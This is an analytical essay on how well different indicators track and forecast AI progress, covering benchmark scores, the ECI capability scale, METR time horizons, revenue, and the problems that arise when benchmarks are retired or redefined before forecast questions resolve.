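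But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI's speedup of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Whether the scenario was too fast or too slow therefore depends on the indicator.

Kwa and colleagues also measure the month by how long a skilled newcomer would take. When they timed people on METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so a task that takes a contractor 167 hours might take a maintainer only 9 to 33. Time horizons match real work even less closely at high reliability. For September 2026, Naam converted ECI scores into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own staff's work.

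### Single benchmark scores and revenue

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the best scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH score was about what they had expected for 2025, and both results fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on recognizing deliberately altered images was slightly slower than they expected.

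The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasts seem much more accurate. A benchmark's first scores also predict its next ones poorly. Few people had tried MATH in 2021, and one reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that scores on the Lambada test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

Forecasts improved once there were more past results to extrapolate from. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

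Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 survey respondents, most of them early in careers related to AI. The last column of the table shows how often their 80% intervals contained the outcome, which would be 80% of the time for well-calibrated forecasters.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
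|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
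| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, which is excellent calibration, but some of the measurements were less reliable than they appear. Gemini 3 Pro's result on RE-Bench covers only five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's own evaluation of o3 had raised the starting score to about 24%, but Epoch AI, whose evaluations decided the question, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

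Revenue has no ceiling and is directly linked to outcomes, but forecasters underestimated it more than any other indicator. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure for that December was about $6.4 billion, and that even from there, the usual assumption of two- to threefold growth would have given at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Benchmarks are easier to forecast partly because a score can't exceed 100%, which limits the error of a one-year forecast.

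In 2023, Open Philanthropy analyzed AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters did better than chance on about 70% of them, but their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers (higher is better). Their errors on benchmark questions also differed from their errors on compute, publications and economic data, so a correction based on benchmark forecasts may not improve the others.

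### Forecasts from compute and from the capability scale

A compute-based timeline estimates how much training compute an AI system would need to reach some level, then projects when developers could afford it. The best-known example is Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, often called Bio Anchors, which based its compute estimates on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave "transformative AI" a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. None of these dates has passed, so the forecast cannot be scored yet.

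*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year as algorithms improve. Estimates from three families of models ranged from no reduction to 50-fold a year. This rate isn't observed directly, and errors in it can move a forecast date by years. Suppose a target requires 1,000 times today's compute with today's algorithms, and compute grows fivefold a year. Developers would reach the target in about 2 years with the sixfold reduction, 4.3 years with no reduction and 1.3 years with the 50-fold reduction.

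The same paper forecasts from the scale behind the ECI, extending growth of 0.55 units a year to about 4.4 units in October 2028. The researchers convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). The conversion is sensitive to small changes in the score, since adding 0.3 units triples the horizon.

The forecast of the scale itself is easier to check. If Epoch AI's score of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet refers to the June 2024 version, then 0.55 units is about 13 ECI points. Extrapolating from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives a best score of about 166 by the fall of 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, after Epoch AI had changed its statistical method. Cotra's January forecast of 169 for the end of the year lies between them. The extrapolation has done well so far, but only over one year. When the researchers tried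 the same approach with data up to September 2024, it slightly underestimated the next year's scores because reasoning models arrived.

### When a question outlives its benchmark

A forecasting question needs an answer on a fixed date, and the indicator it relies on may be discontinued before then. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April, and the organizers voided the question.

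Voiding questions can bias a forecaster's record. Suppose ten questions each ask whether the best score on a benchmark will pass 90%, and on five of them it does. If maintainers retire three of those five benchmarks before the deadline because models have beaten them, voiding the questions leaves two successes in seven, or 29% instead of 50%. Forecasters who expected fast progress will then look less accurate than they were.

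Redefining an indicator can do more damage because the forecast question still gets an answer. Suppose someone forecast in January 2026 that the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would reach 65 by September. Claude Fable 5 reached 64.9 on the version used in January, but by September the index had moved to version 4.3, on which the same model scored 50 and the best model scored 53. If the question didn't specify a version, this accurate forecast would have been counted as 12 points too high.

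Question writers can name the exact version of a test, the settings, and a second evaluator in case the first stops testing. They can also accept results from any source, as Steinhardt did when he asked for the highest credibly claimed score by any system. The question can then still be resolved if a leaderboard closes, but someone must judge which claims are credible, and laboratories may test under different conditions.

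Another defense is to specify what happens if a benchmark is replaced. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies a question from the 2026 edition of the survey. If METR releases a new suite, the question switches to it, provided that the suite is a clear successor and its tasks are comparably difficult at the same length. METR introduced a new suite in November, and the previous revision had already changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so it is hard to confirm that the tasks are comparably difficult.

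The survey also supplies a fixed method of calculation, without which the clause would not be enough. METR has published doubling times of 89, 110, 131 and 196 days (2.9, 3.6, 4.3 and 6.4 months), depending on the suite and the starting year, and each falls in a different answer range on Manifold. A question writer could also require the evaluator to run several models on both suites and publish the conversion between the suites before the deadline.

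Revisions to an indicator also affect forecasts that don't need to be formally resolved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened two forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 months for the other. One of its three reasons was that METR's revised suite showed a faster trend.

### Lewis's argument about equal steps

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, so claims that progress has accelerated may be artefacts.

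Suppose the best models at the end of five successive years score 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160. The yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20 after the third year. But if each point below 120 represents twice as much ability as each point above it, then on a scale with equal points the models would score 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160, a steady gain of 20 points a year. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which scale is right.

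According to Lewis, the ECI relies on an assumed curve to get more than a ranking of the models from the data. A stricter version of item response theory assumes that all questions separate strong from weak models equally sharply. Its scale has equal steps in one sense, because each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. But it would still measure how well models answer questions, which may not rise at the same rate as their capability.

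Lewis adds that benchmark writers choose questions that separate current models, which can make steady progress look faster. School testers face a similar problem when they link exams for successive grades, because the measured gap between grades depends on the method they use.

Lewis suggests that METR's series contains a related artefact. People need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, so a steady rise in the share of tasks a model completes becomes exponential growth in its time horizon. On METR's suite, a rise of about 6 percentage points in that share corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. METR also built the suite from a set of tasks lasting seconds and another of longer tasks, which meet at roughly 25% of the total score. Growth in the time horizon speeds up at about that point, in 2024. Many new reasoning tests entered the ECI around the same time. Both indicators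 may show an acceleration because their mix of tests changed, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that progress sped up.

### Do the growth rates agree?

Some scales predict better than others, whether or not their steps are equal. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at one date, used each to predict later models' results, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. On three of its four indicators, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, although several accelerating curves came close. Assuming that the old rate would continue would have produced larger errors on all three.

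The three indicators are not independent. METR's time horizon is now one of the ECI's benchmarks, the mathematics index shares FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME with the ECI, and all three analyses use the same S-shaped curve.

Progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, according to the paper behind the ECI. The paper compares this with the change in METR's doubling time from seven months to four, a factor of 1.75. The agreement is encouraging, but the detection method is unreliable because it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none.

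Nguyen and Fithian found that, for tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, multiplying the human time by a given factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, but they say they do not challenge the exponential growth. When ErnestScribbler varied the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Both reanalyses use METR's tasks, so neither can show whether other tasks would give the same trend. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was half as long as on METR's tasks over a similar period, which suggests that growth is exponential on both sets of tasks but that its rate depends on the tasks.

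The dispute has mattered more since METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the doubling refers to the company's progress on the ECI since October 2025, so Lewis's objection applies to it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much other evidence supports the estimate.

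Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts in response. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

METR's own time horizons allow a rough check of its central estimate of a twofold speed-up. The ECI's usual 14 points a year corresponds to the horizon doubling about every 4.3 months, so at twice that pace it should double about every two months. In November METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which implies a speed-up of about 1.2, just below METR's range. This doesn't refute the estimate, because Anthropic may have stronger unreleased models and METR's trend may include models from before the speed-up. But it does suggest that forecasters should not rely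 on the central estimate alone.

Forecasts of prices and revenue avoid the problem of unequal steps because they are in dollars. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of AI progress because they measure something people already value. But in the 2025 survey, forecasters underestimated revenue growth more than growth in any other indicator.

The table compares the main kinds of indicator on the four properties and on their forecasting records. "Too short" means too few dated forecasts have come due to judge the record.

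| Indicator | No ceiling | Old cases can be re-measured | Growth rate survives revision | Link to outcomes | Forecasting record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark score | No | Yes, while the model and test remain available | No, if the test changes | Weak | Poor for 2022, good for 2023 and 2025, all about a year ahead |
| Composite index with changing tests | No | Partly | No | Weak | Too short |
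| Capability scale (ECI) | Yes, if its maker keeps adding harder tests | Partly, because refitting changes old scores | Mostly, but the steps may be unequal | Indirect | Close after one year; too short beyond that |
| Time horizon | In principle, but each suite saturates | Partly, because developers withdraw models | Partly: small changes for errors in human times, larger ones for new tasks | Weak for real projects | Long-run trend too slow; the 2024 trend close so far |
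| Head-to-head ratings | Yes | Yes, if evaluators keep the answers | Too short | Shows judges' preferences | Too short |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, if developers disclose enough | Depends on which models count | Weaker since reasoning models | Long-range timelines not yet due |
| Price of fixed capability | Yes | Partly, from archived prices and old models | No, estimates differ widely by method | Direct for buyers | Too short |
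| Adoption surveys | No | No | No, if the question changes | Fairly direct, but says little about intensity | Too short |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | Too short | Direct | Forecast for 2025 about half the outcome |
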